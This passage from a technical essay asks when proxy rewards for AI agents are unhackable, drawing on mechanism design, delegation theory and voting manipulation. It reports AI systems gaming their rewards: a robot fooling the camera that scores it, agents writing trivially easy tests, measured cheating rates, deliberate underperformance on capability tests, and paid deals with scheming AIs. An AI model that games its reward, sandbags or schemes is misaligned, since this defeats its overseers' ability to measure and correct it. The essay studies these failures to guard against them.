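The correction must also be outside the agent's control. In the town, A's report can't change the prices A faces. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead positioned itself between the object and the camera, fooling the learned model that scored it. The robot could influence the picture its score depended on, as if A could change A's own prices.

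### Paying for the right action

Many more payments work if the designer needs only the agent's best policy to be right. Any positive payment for the kitchen, whether 0.01 or 5, makes cleaning all three rooms the robot's best policy. Economists usually study payments this way, with a principal who pays an agent to act in the principal's interest.

*Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023) gives a small example. The principal gets 8 from the agent's second action and 2 from its third, but the agent prefers the third. A payment of 2.1 raises the agent's reward for the second action from 4 to 6.1, which is enough to change its choice and leaves the principal with 5.9. If the principal overpays, at 5.5, the agent still chooses the second action, but the principal keeps only 2.5.

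The same idea works over many steps and with several agents. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) considers a principal who can't see the agent's actions and commits at each step to a payment for each possible result. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for finding payments that make the desired actions the agent's best choice, at a negligible cost to the principal. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses payments to make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two agents would otherwise do better by betraying the other.

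These guarantees apply only if the agent finds its best response to the payments and the principal knows which results are good.

### Paying AI systems that have their own goals

Some researchers want to offer payments to AI systems that have acquired goals their developers didn't intend. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes compensating such a system for helping make later systems safe. Such a deal is closer to mechanism design than adding a term to a reward is, because the system may have private information about what it wants and what it has done.

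The designer still has to attach the payment to something observable, and that can be hackable. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a hypothetical offer of $5,000 for each piece of verifiable evidence that a system has schemed, or secretly worked against its developers. A system could respond by scheming so that it has evidence to sell. The offer pays more for scheming and confessing than for never scheming, even though the developers would prefer that the system never schemed.

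It's also unclear whether money can measure these systems' preferences at all. Transformer reports an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic, who let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do. They sometimes also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to raise its objection with Fish did.

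A system that only wants reward would be easier to pay. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes such systems as cheap to satisfy, but warns that somebody else might outbid the developer. The developer would then no longer control the payments the system responds to, and the system's effective reward would include terms the developer didn't choose.

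## Which limits on an agent's policies make a proxy unhackable?

The limits that make a proxy unhackable either leave gaps between the allowed policies or hold fixed whatever the proxy gets wrong. Excluding bad or erratic policies isn't enough, because the remaining policies still include an open set. A designer could instead reward the agent for what the proxy leaves out, but this creates a new proxy, which is hackable unless the added reward is exactly right.

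### Finitely many policies

Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent has only finitely many policies, for example because it must act deterministically, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

The original statement of the theorem left out a condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of any two policies lie on one line. So do those of the three policies of a robot that can clean only the attic, with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1. A proxy that gives the attic a positive value ranks these three policies correctly, a negative value reverses the ranking, and a value of zero makes the proxy trivial.

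To prove the corrected theorem, we gradually change the true reward R into its opposite, −R, which ranks all the policies in reverse. Returns change continuously along the way, so two policies must tie before their order can reverse. We stop at the first tie between two policies that have different returns under R. The reward at that point doesn't reverse the order of any pair, so it is unhackable, and the new tie means it isn't equivalent to R.

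The path has to avoid trivial rewards, or the first tie might be a tie between all the policies. A reward is trivial if it is perpendicular to every difference between the policies' visit counts. When the visit counts lie on one line, this is a single condition, so the trivial rewards separate R from −R and every path must cross them. Otherwise there are at least two independent conditions, so the trivial rewards have too few dimensions to separate R from −R, and the path can go around them. The original proof counted independent visit counts instead of independent differences between them, but two policies have two independent visit counts and only one independent difference.

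### How much error a finite set tolerates

In the two-state environment from earlier sections, the return is a constant plus αx + βy, where x and y are the visit counts for leaving state 0 and state 1. Only the direction of the arrow (α, β) affects how a reward ranks policies. The four deterministic policies are at (0, 0.5), (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1, 1). Each of the six pairs of policies ties when the arrow lies along a different line through the origin. These six lines divide the plane into 12 sectors, one for each ranking without ties that a reward can produce.

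There are 24 ways to rank four policies, but only 12 of them can come from a reward. For example, if always taking action 0 and always taking action 1 are both better than always staying, then always switching must be the best of the four. The rewards that produce a given ranking form a sector with two edges, and on each edge one pair of policies ties. For each of the 12 rankings, a designer can therefore tie exactly two of the six pairs, one at a time, without reversing any others. Skalse and colleagues found these numbers by computer.

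Suppose the true reward is 0 for staying in state 0, 3 for leaving it, and 1 for either action in state 1. The proxy is the same except that it gives r for leaving state 1. If r is strictly between 0 and 2, the proxy ranks the four deterministic policies as the true reward does. If r is 2, always taking action 0 ties with always staying, and if r is 0, always taking action 1 ties with always switching. The proxy is hackable only if r is below 0 or above 2. If the agent can also act at random, the proxy is unhackable only if r = 1.

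The same picture holds for any finite set in which the true reward ties no two policies. A proxy is equivalent to the true reward if, for every pair of policies, it gives the better one a higher return. The equivalent proxies form a cone, which has volume because a small enough change to a proxy can't close any of a finite number of gaps in return. The other unhackable proxies, which the theorem guarantees exist, all lie on the cone's boundary, where at least one pair of policies ties. A proxy drawn from a distribution spread smoothly over all rewards has a positive probability of being equivalent and zero probability of landing on the boundary. The main benefit of a finite policy set is that the proxy can be slightly wrong and still rank every policy correctly.

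If the true reward does tie some policies, a proxy can break the ties without becoming hackable. The cleaning robot's owner values the three rooms equally, so the true reward ties the three policies that clean a single room. With eight deterministic policies, a proxy is unhackable if no room is worth more than the other two together. If we draw a proxy's three room values at random between 0 and 1, it meets this condition half the time but is almost never equivalent to the true reward.

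The tolerance shrinks as the policies get closer together. Let the true reward be (1, 1, 1) and the proxy (1, 1, k), so only the kitchen's value can be wrong.

| Probabilities the robot can choose for each room | Number of policies | Values of k that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 8 | 0 to 2 |
| Multiples of 0.1 | 1,331 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Multiples of 0.01 | 1,030,301 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| Any | Infinite | 1 |

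Any two different true returns differ by at least one step of the grid. The probability of cleaning the kitchen changes by at most 1 between policies, so an error in k no larger than one step can't outweigh that difference.

A designer who needs only a good final policy can tolerate larger errors in the proxy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the standard bound: if the proxy return of every policy in a finite set is within ε of its true return, the policy with the highest proxy return has a true return at most 2ε below the best in the set. This holds because the proxy can overrate the chosen policy by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. The paper warns that an error that is small in every test may be much larger for the policies that optimisation finds.

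### Proxies that only remove distinctions

People often hope a proxy will be a simpler version of what they want. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification of the true reward if it reverses no pair of policies, keeps every tie and adds at least one new tie. The attic-and-bedroom proxy, (1, 1, 0), is unhackable when the true reward is (1, 1, 1), but it is not a simplification because it separates cleaning only the attic from cleaning only the kitchen, which the true reward ties.

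To find out whether a non-trivial simplification exists, we sort the policies into groups with equal true return. Within each group, we take the differences between the policies' visit counts, which show how behaviour can vary without affecting the true return. Let d be the number of independent directions among these differences in all the groups together, and let D be the number of independent directions among the differences between all policies. A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if

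d ≤ D − 2.

A simplification of R must keep every tie in R. The rewards that keep these ties form a space of D − d dimensions, if we ignore differences that don't affect the ranking. The path from R to −R has to stay inside this space and avoid the trivial reward at its centre, which is possible only if the space has at least two dimensions. In one dimension, every path from R to −R passes through the trivial reward.

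For the cleaning robot, D is 3. The true reward (1, 1, 1) ties the attic with the bedroom and the bedroom with the kitchen, so d is 2 and no non-trivial simplification exists. The true reward (1, 1.5, 2) ties no two policies, so d is 0 and non-trivial simplifications exist, including (1, 1, 1).

In the two-state environment, D is 2. A reward that ties no deterministic policies has a simplification, but a reward that ties two of them has none, because tying a third would make all four equal. Skalse and colleagues define D by counting independent visit counts rather than independent differences between them. Their definition gives 3 here, so the formula would wrongly allow a simplification of a reward that already has a tie.

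### Infinite sets with no open subset

Some policy sets are infinite but contain no open set, so neither theorem covers them. Skalse and colleagues give two examples. We can illustrate both with an agent that has one state and three actions, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 3, 2 and 0.

Suppose the agent can either take action a for certain or choose any mixture of b and c. The proxy (1, 0, 0) is unhackable on this set because it ranks a above every mixture, as the true reward does, and gives all the mixtures the same value.

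Suppose instead that the agent can take b for certain or choose any mixture of a and c. Taking a with probability 0.1 and c otherwise has a true value of 0.3 and a proxy value of 0.1, while b has a true value of 2 and a proxy value of 0, so the proxy is hackable. Every useful proxy on this set must give b a value exactly two thirds of the way from c's value to a's, just as if the agent could mix all three actions.

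Finding an unhackable proxy can thus be as hard for a single line of random policies as for the set of all policies. The first set avoids this problem because the mixtures of b and c never come close to a. Skalse and colleagues don't have a general test for infinite sets of this kind.

### Errors in a model of the environment

The theorem about finite sets has no counterpart for world models, the predictions some agents use for planning. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample with two states and two actions. The agent earns 1 point for taking action 0 in state 0 or action 1 in state 1, and nothing otherwise. It has three policies. One earns a point at every step, another never earns a point, and the third always takes action 0, so it earns a point only in state 0.

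The agent is equally likely to start in either state, so the third policy's return is always strictly between those of the other two. Every possible world model therefore ranks the policies in the same order, even though their visit counts don't lie on a line.

This counterexample is harmless for the designer, because no error in the world model could mislead the agent. The tolerance for small errors does carry over to world models, because returns change continuously with the transition probabilities. If finitely many policies all have different returns in the real environment, a sufficiently accurate world model ranks them correctly. The paper leaves open which finite sets of policies allow a world model that is unexploitable without being equivalent to the real environment.

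### Do real agents have so few policies?

A neural network that chooses actions usually calculates a score for each action and converts the scores into positive probabilities. If the network can adjust the scores in each state separately, it can produce every policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state. These policies form an open set, so the proxy theorem applies.

A language model has far too few parameters to adjust its response to every input separately. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words or word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten. Its policies therefore form a thin surface in the space of all policies, which contains no open subset of that space. But the parameters themselves can change slightly in any direction, and both returns change smoothly with them. If, at any setting of the parameters, the true return and the proxy return rise fastest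 in different directions, a small step can raise one and lower the other, as in the proof for world models. This can happen with as few as two parameters.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so strictly speaking every digital agent has finitely many policies. But the steps between those policies are tiny, so this allows very little error in the proxy. A robot that could set its probabilities to seven decimal places would tolerate an error of one part in ten million in the kitchen's value.

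Designers work with small finite sets of policies when they choose among finished candidates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompts as three ways of searching a class of policies under a budget. Someone who tests 20 prompts on a fixed model and keeps the best is searching a set of 20 policies. Ranking even these 20 correctly is hard, because if their true success rates are spread uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the closest two differ by only 1/399 on average.

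*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable on an even smaller set, which contains only the proxy's own best policy and a trusted reference policy. So if the proxy ranks its best policy above the reference, that policy is not worse than the reference under the true reward. The guarantee does not cover the policies the agent passes through during training.

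### Acting without randomness

A designer can make an agent deterministic by having it always take the action with the highest score.

Restricting an agent to deterministic policies helps less in a large environment. A robot in a house with 30 rooms has more than a billion deterministic policies. If each room is worth between 0 and 1 and no two policies tie, at least two policies must have returns that differ by less than 0.00000003. Misjudging the value of a single room by that amount can reverse the order of those two policies, though the resulting loss of return would be just as small.

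The environment can also supply the randomness that the agent lacks. If the cleaning robot sees a random number from 1 to 100 before it starts, it can clean the attic with probability 0.45 by cleaning it only when the number is 45 or lower. Its deterministic policies can now clean each room with any whole-percentage probability, so the safe range for the kitchen's value shrinks from 0–2 to 0.99–1.01.

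### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

Suppose a language model's answers to some question are bad 50% of the time and good 49% of the time, and the other 1% fool the automatic scorer. Bad, good and fooling answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the designer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The expected true reward rises from 0.49 with one answer to 0.93 with six, then falls to 0.37 with 100.

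*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, the true reward along such a family of policies either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. In the example, the proxy correctly ranks all the policies with n from 1 to 6. But the designer can find the turning point only by measuring the true reward.

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, draws at random from the top fraction q of a trusted policy's answers, as ranked by the proxy. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. With q = 0.5, the model in the example gives a good answer 98% of the time and fools the scorer 2% of the time. With q = 0.1, it gives a good answer 90% of the time and fools the scorer 10% of the time. The proxy is still hackable, because moving from q = 0.5 to q = 0.1 raises the expected proxy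 reward from 1.02 to 1.10 and lowers the true reward from 0.98 to 0.90. However poor the proxy is, the model fools the scorer at most 1/q times as often as the trusted policy does, but this keeps fooling rare only if the trusted policy rarely does it.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested a version of this on a small grid. Up to four tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. An ordinary learning agent earned a high observed reward and a low true reward. The quantilising agent often settled on a good tile and earned a similar observed reward but a much higher true reward, though its results varied much more between runs.

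Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that limiting optimisation in this way is worthwhile, since it restricts the agent's planning on every task, including those where the proxy is fine. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is more positive about limits in general. It proves that, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it will cause a catastrophe. But it also proves that, with any amount of information, some proxy improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A designer would still have to find the right proxy and limit.

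### Constraints

A constraint usually caps how often an agent may do something. Such a cap is linear in the visit counts, so it cuts off part of the region of possible visit counts along a flat surface. The remaining region normally still has volume, so the proxy is still hackable.

Suppose the cleaning robot must clean the kitchen with probability at least 0.9, and its proxy is (1, 1, 0). If it cleans the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.45, its true return is 1.45. Lowering the kitchen's probability to 0.9 and raising the attic's to 0.5 increases the proxy return by 0.05 and decreases the true return by 0.05. The proxy is still hackable, but under this constraint no change that raises the proxy return can lower the true return by 0.1 or more.

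If the robot must always clean the kitchen, the proxy becomes completely safe. The true return is then the proxy return plus 1 under every allowed policy, so the two rewards are equivalent, even though the robot can still choose any probabilities for the attic and bedroom. In general, a proxy is safe if the part of the true reward it omits has the same total under every allowed policy. Constraining the robot requires less knowledge than payments do, because the designer must know that the kitchen matters but not whether it is worth 1 or 5. The constraint doesn't help with omissions the designer hasn't noticed.

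### Short planning horizons

An agent that plans only a short way ahead has less opportunity to exploit errors in its world model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* measures how far ahead an agent plans by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the world model misplaces at most 1% of the probability for any action. With an effective horizon of up to 11 steps, the model cannot reverse the order of two policies whose returns differ by more than 1 both in reality and in the model. With 100 steps, it can reverse the order of policies whose returns differ by almost 50 in both, which is half of the highest possible return. The guarantee holds for every policy set, but an agent with a shorter horizon may ignore later consequences that matter.

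A more drastic version is myopic training, in which each action earns credit only for its immediate reward. *MONA* (2025) notes that this is equivalent to setting γ to 0. If an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program itself, ordinary training could teach it to write tests so easy that any program passes. Under myopic training, later success doesn't add to the reward for writing the tests, so the agent has no incentive to make them easy. To get useful long-term behaviour, MONA also rewards each step according to how much an overseer approves of it, given where it is likely to lead.

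Myopic training changes the reward used to rank policies without removing any policies. The overseer's approval is itself a proxy, so the proxy theorem still applies, but hacking the overseer's approval of a single step may be harder than hacking the outcome of a long plan.

### Delegation without payments

Bengt Holmström started the economic theory of limiting an agent's choices. His *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984) cites Gibbard's theorem and Groves's work on payments, both from the same 1973 issue of *Econometrica*. It studies a principal who needs a decision from a better-informed agent with slightly different goals, and who can't use payments.

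If the principal doesn't use chance either, all they can do is choose a set of permitted decisions, just as a strategy-proof rule for a single voter amounts to a list of outcomes that can win. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) writes the problem as choosing a set D to maximise

E[u(y(θ), θ)],

where θ is what the agent knows, y(θ) is the agent's favourite decision in D, and u is the principal's payoff.

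Suppose a company's owner wants a department's budget to match its needs, which are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Only the manager knows the needs, and the manager always wants a fixed amount more than the department needs. For both, the loss from a budget is proportional to the square of its distance from their ideal. The owner does best by letting the manager choose any budget up to a cap.

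| How much more the manager wants | Best cap | Average squared error with the cap | Without a cap | With a fixed budget of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 87 | 100 | 833 |
| 30 | 70 | 540 | 900 | 833 |
| 50 | 50 | 833 | 2,500 | 833 |

The best cap equals the average need in the cases where the cap takes effect. For example, if the manager wants 10 more than the need, a cap of 90 takes effect when the need is above 80, and the average need is then 90. If the manager wants at least 50 more, the owner does best by allowing no choice. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) derives the best set of allowed choices in general and shows that it is an interval, as here, when the two people's preferences are sufficiently aligned.

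Gaps between the permitted decisions can help when there are few possible situations. Suppose the department needs either 0 or 100, and the owner permits only those two budgets. A manager who wants 20 more than the department needs would prefer 20 in the first case and 120 in the second, but chooses 0 and 100, as the owner wishes. Any excess below 50 is harmless, just as gaps between deterministic policies make small errors in a proxy harmless. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, found that with finitely many situations, the best set of permitted decisions never lets the agent have their ideal decision.

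A principal who can use lotteries can make an option less attractive by adding randomness, much as a price would. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) applies this to a principal who doesn't know how likely each situation is and wants the best worst-case guarantee. In some situations, the principal lets the agent have the ideal decision. In others, the agent gets a lottery, which may or may not depend on its report. The agent gets no discretion if the least it ever wants is at least as much as the most the principal ever wants.

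In delegation theory, the owner accepts some hackability. Under the cap of 90, a manager whose department needs 50 still prefers a budget of 60 to one of 50, while the owner prefers 50. The owner allows this because the manager's knowledge helps more than the error hurts. A designer who already knew the best policy would permit only that one, so limits have a downside precisely when the agent knows something useful.

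*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for AI systems. Delegating a particular kind of decision to a misaligned system can be rational if the system knows more or has access to better options, but delegating every decision requires nearly perfect alignment. Access to better options also adds risk, because the system may be able to reach much worse ones too.

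*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers a designer who doesn't know how capable or how biased an AI system is. The designer tests the system and then decides which actions to permit. A capable system can deliberately do badly on the tests, but a weak one can't pretend to be capable. If more capable systems are less biased, the designer can do as well as if they knew everything, because a system that shows its ability earns more freedom. If more capable systems are more biased, the designer would want to restrict them more, so they would hide their ability. The designer then does best to permit the same actions whatever the test results.

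When an agent acts for a user, limits that depend on what the user reports are vulnerable in the same way. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves that if a guardrail blocks an honest user's best action but allows it after some other report, honesty is no longer the user's best choice. Suppose a bidding agent limits self-described beginners to bids of 50 but lets self-described experts bid 80. A beginner whose best bid is 80 will claim to be an expert. To keep beginners honest, the designer must either let them bid 80 or stop everyone from doing so.

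## Is it enough that manipulation be rare, hard to find or small?

Neither theorem covers how often failures occur or how much harm they do. One set of ballots is enough to make a voting rule manipulable, and one pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable. A designer who can't remove every failure might still accept failures that are rare, hard to find or small.

### How often a lie pays

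Plurality with three voters, three outcomes and alphabetical tie-breaking has 216 combinations of true rankings, few enough to check in full. If two voters share a favourite, that outcome wins whatever the third voter does, so nobody can gain by lying. In the other 48 combinations each outcome gets one vote and a wins. A voter who ranks a last can then gain by voting for their second choice, which gives that outcome two votes. At least one voter ranks a last in 36 of these 48 combinations, so somebody can gain by lying in one combination out of six. Each voter has five false rankings to choose from, which makes 3,240 possible lies across all the combinations, and 96 of them succeed, about 3%.

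Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011; preliminary version 2008) asked in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* whether every reasonable rule can be manipulated at some minimum rate. They assume that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others. They measure a rule's distance from the exceptions by ε, the smallest share of ballot combinations on which the winner must change to produce a dictatorship or a rule with only two possible outcomes. For plurality with three voters, ε is 7/27. Excluding either b or c means changing the winner in the 7 of 27 combinations of first choices where that candidate wins, and producing a dictatorship would take more changes.

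Suppose the true rankings are drawn at random and one voter replaces their ballot with a random one. Friedgut and colleagues proved that the probability of a gain, summed over all voters, is at least Cε⁶, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of voters. If the rule treats all outcomes alike, the sum is at least C′ε², where C′ is much larger than C. The proof, like Gibbard's, uses Arrow's theorem. If random lies rarely succeed, the choice between a and b hardly depends on where voters place c. Such a rule can be turned into a method of comparing outcomes in pairs that seldom produces a cycle. A quantitative version of Arrow's theorem shows that any such method is close to a dictatorship or nearly always puts one particular outcome at the top or the bottom.

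Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, extended the result to any number of outcomes. With n voters and k outcomes, the probability that somebody can gain by lying is at least

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

For three voters and three outcomes this bound is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰, while the true figure for plurality is 1/6. Any manipulable rule for three outcomes can be manipulated on at least one of its 6ⁿ ballot combinations, which gives a trivial bound of 1/6ⁿ. The formula improves on this only from roughly 400 voters, where both numbers are below 10⁻²⁹⁰. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds aren't tight and that they didn't try to optimise them. They wanted a bound that shrinks like a power of n, whereas 1/6ⁿ shrinks exponentially. So the theorem excludes rules for which manipulation becomes exponentially rare as the electorate grows. It isn't evidence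 that manipulation is common in any actual election.

Manipulation by a single voter can be quite rare. Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality with n voters, the share of ballot combinations on which any one voter can gain by manipulating shrinks like 1/√n, so with a million voters it is about one in a thousand. For groups, Conitzer and Walsh describe a result by Lirong Xia and Conitzer that covers a very large class of rules, under some assumptions about how votes are distributed. As n grows, the probability that a group can change the result goes to zero if the group grows more slowly than √n, and to one if it grows faster.

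All these figures depend on the assumed distribution of votes. Friedgut and colleagues point out that no such theorem could hold for every distribution, since for any rule we could put all the probability on sets of ballots where nobody gains by misreporting. Real votes are not uniformly distributed, and a voter has far more opportunity to manipulate a close race than a landslide.

### How often a proxy misleads

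One vote among a million rarely decides anything, so a single voter seldom gains by lying. But an agent with a proxy reward determines its policy by itself, so its influence is not diluted in this way.

The angle between two rewards gives a simple measure of how often they disagree. Suppose we change a random policy slightly, with every direction of change equally likely. If the directions in which the true return and the proxy return rise fastest are θ degrees apart, the two rewards disagree about whether the change is an improvement with probability θ/180. Of the changes that raise the proxy return, the same fraction lower the true return. For the cleaning robot with a true reward of (1, 1, 1), the proxies (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0.99) are both hackable, but the first is about 35 degrees off and disagrees with the true reward on roughly 20% of small changes, while the second is 0.27 degrees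 off and disagrees on 0.15%.

Training doesn't change the policy at random, though, and it can avoid all of these mistakes. Suppose the robot starts by cleaning each room with probability 0.5 and always changes its policy in the direction that raises the proxy (1, 1, 0) fastest. It ends up always cleaning the attic and bedroom, and cleaning the kitchen half the time. Its true return rises from 1.5 to 2.5 without ever falling.

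*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true return. The researchers built random environments of four kinds, including grids, trees and a cliff the agent can fall off, with up to 512 states. In each environment they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward and blended in the other to make increasingly inaccurate proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, which produced 30,400 data points. The true return ended below an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments, although the proxy theorem implies that almost every inexact proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues cite a higher rate from a 2022 study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. We can't infer much about other proxies from either rate, because the first set of proxies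 was random and the second was designed to be faulty.

The security startup Gray Swan tests finished AI agents across 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reported that the share of runs in which an agent cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The theorem can't explain this difference, because it applies equally to the rewards used to train both models if both were inexact. A rate of zero would not refute the theorem either, since an agent may never come across the policies that its reward ranks wrongly. The tracker also doesn't examine the training rewards, so it can't show whether training rewarded cheating or the agent learned to cheat in some other way. And the rates depend on the choice of scenarios, much as the voting bounds depend on the assumption that all rankings are equally likely.

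### Defences that rest on difficulty

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that manipulation might not matter if voters couldn't work out how to do it. They considered a voter who knows everybody else's ballots and wants a favourite candidate to win. Under the rule that gives points for each place on the ballot, the voter can put the favourite first and then fill each remaining place with any candidate who can take it without overtaking the favourite. If at some point no remaining candidate can take the next place, no ballot will make the favourite win.

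For other rules the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. One such rule is the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to the next remaining candidate on each. Menton and Singh (2011), in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*, present the proof, which goes back to Bartholdi and James Orlin. It starts from an NP-hard puzzle in which one must choose, from a collection of three-element sets, some that together cover every element exactly once. The proof turns this puzzle into an election in which each set has its own group of candidates, and the manipulating voter's ranking determines which of them drop out early. The voter's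 preferred candidate wins only if the eliminations correspond to an exact cover, so a fast way to manipulate every such election would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

Finding a manipulation can be hard with only three outcomes if votes have different weights and several voters cooperate. Under the veto rule, each voter votes against the outcome they rank last, and the outcome with the least weight against it wins. Suppose outcome a already has a weight of 5 against it, and three cooperating voters with weights of 2, 4 and 6 want it to win. If the voter with weight 6 vetoes b and the other two veto c, then b and c each have 6 against them, and a wins. With weights of 2, 2 and 8 the voters fail, because b or c always has at most 4 against it. With many voters, they have to divide a long list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-hard. Conitzer and Walsh note that the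 problem becomes easy if the weights are small.

NP-hardness describes the worst cases as problems grow, so we can infer little from it about a particular election. With five candidates, a voter can try all 120 ballots. With twenty, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ballots, but Conitzer and Walsh describe an algorithm for the single transferable vote whose running time grows like 1.62ᵐ for m candidates, and 1.62²⁰ is only about 15,500. Toby Walsh found in 2010 that the algorithm often ran quickly even with hundreds of candidates. Under the points rule, it is NP-hard for two cooperating voters to work out whether they can manipulate the result, but a simple method never needs more than one voter beyond the minimum.

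Mossel and Rácz conclude more generally that computational hardness can't hide manipulation completely. Their theorem shows that a voter who randomly shuffles four neighbouring outcomes on their ballot gains with a probability that is at least a power of 1/n, 1/k and ε. But this guaranteed probability is so small that a voter relying on it might have to try more than 10⁴¹ ballots. The algorithms that work on realistic elections are stronger evidence against relying on hardness to prevent manipulation. Friedgut and colleagues note that, under an earlier theorem of the same kind, most voters might still have no way to find a profitable lie, while a few could do so easily.

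A defence that relies on manipulation being hard to find weakens as the optimiser gets stronger, because difficulty depends on the searcher as well as the rule. Strategy-proofness doesn't have this weakness. Under the median rule for single-peaked preferences, even a voter with unlimited computing power can't gain by lying.

A further problem in reward design is that an agent finds good policies and hacks by the same search, which the designer wants to succeed. Honest voting, by contrast, requires no search, so a society can make lies as hard to find as it likes without burdening honest voters. In a small environment, the agent's search can always succeed. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* notes that finding the best policy for a proxy is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently.

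In larger environments the search may fail for a long time and then succeed suddenly. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and true returns rise together until the true return collapses and the proxy keeps rising. They also mention the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that researchers had used for years. Better optimisation produced a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. Good behaviour under weak optimisers is therefore only weak evidence that a proxy will behave well under strong ones.

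### Counting only large reversals

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". They suggest counting a reversed pair of policies only if the true returns differ by more than ε, or weighting pairs by how likely the agent is to encounter them. The weighting would also address their objection that the definition counts brilliant policies the agent would never find.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out a version of the first suggestion for errors in a model of the environment. Two models are ε-exploitable if each prefers a different one of two policies and both preferences exceed ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any action. No reversal of this size is possible as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

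H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1 this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, which gives the 11 steps mentioned in the previous section for a model that misplaces 1% of the probability. A model that misplaces 0.01% is safe for 101 steps, so planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

The proof relies on a known limit to how much a wrong model can distort the return of a single policy. With an effective horizon of h steps, the limit is

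B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

If one model ranked π above π′ by more than ε and the other ranked π′ above π by more than ε, their errors on these two policies would add up to more than 2ε. At least one error would then exceed ε, which is impossible if B is no larger than ε. The bound can't be improved, because the environment described earlier, with a state the agent can never return to, reaches it exactly. The paper also gives a rule that is easier to remember: no reversal exceeds δ times the square of the horizon, which is 100δ for γ = 0.9 and 10,000δ for γ = 0.99. With δ = 1%, the rule gives 1 for γ = 0.9, close to the exact limit of 0.83. For γ = 0.99 it gives 100, which rules nothing out because 100 is the highest return possible, while the exact limit is just under 50.

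The same argument gives a smaller limit for rewards. If the proxy is wrong by at most η for every state and action, no return is off by more than ηh, so no reversal can exceed ηh under both rewards. With η = 0.01 and a horizon of 100 steps, that limit is 1, compared with nearly 50 for the world model. The world model's limit is larger because its errors affect the states the agent is predicted to reach as well as the rewards it is predicted to receive.

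So tolerating small reversals makes some inexact proxies acceptable, whereas the strict definition accepts none on an open set of policies. But the bound requires the proxy to be nearly right everywhere. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, often ones that nobody considered when choosing the proxy.

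### Stopping early

A designer can also limit how far the agent optimizes the proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains why the true return often rises before it falls as optimization continues, and derives a point at which to stop.

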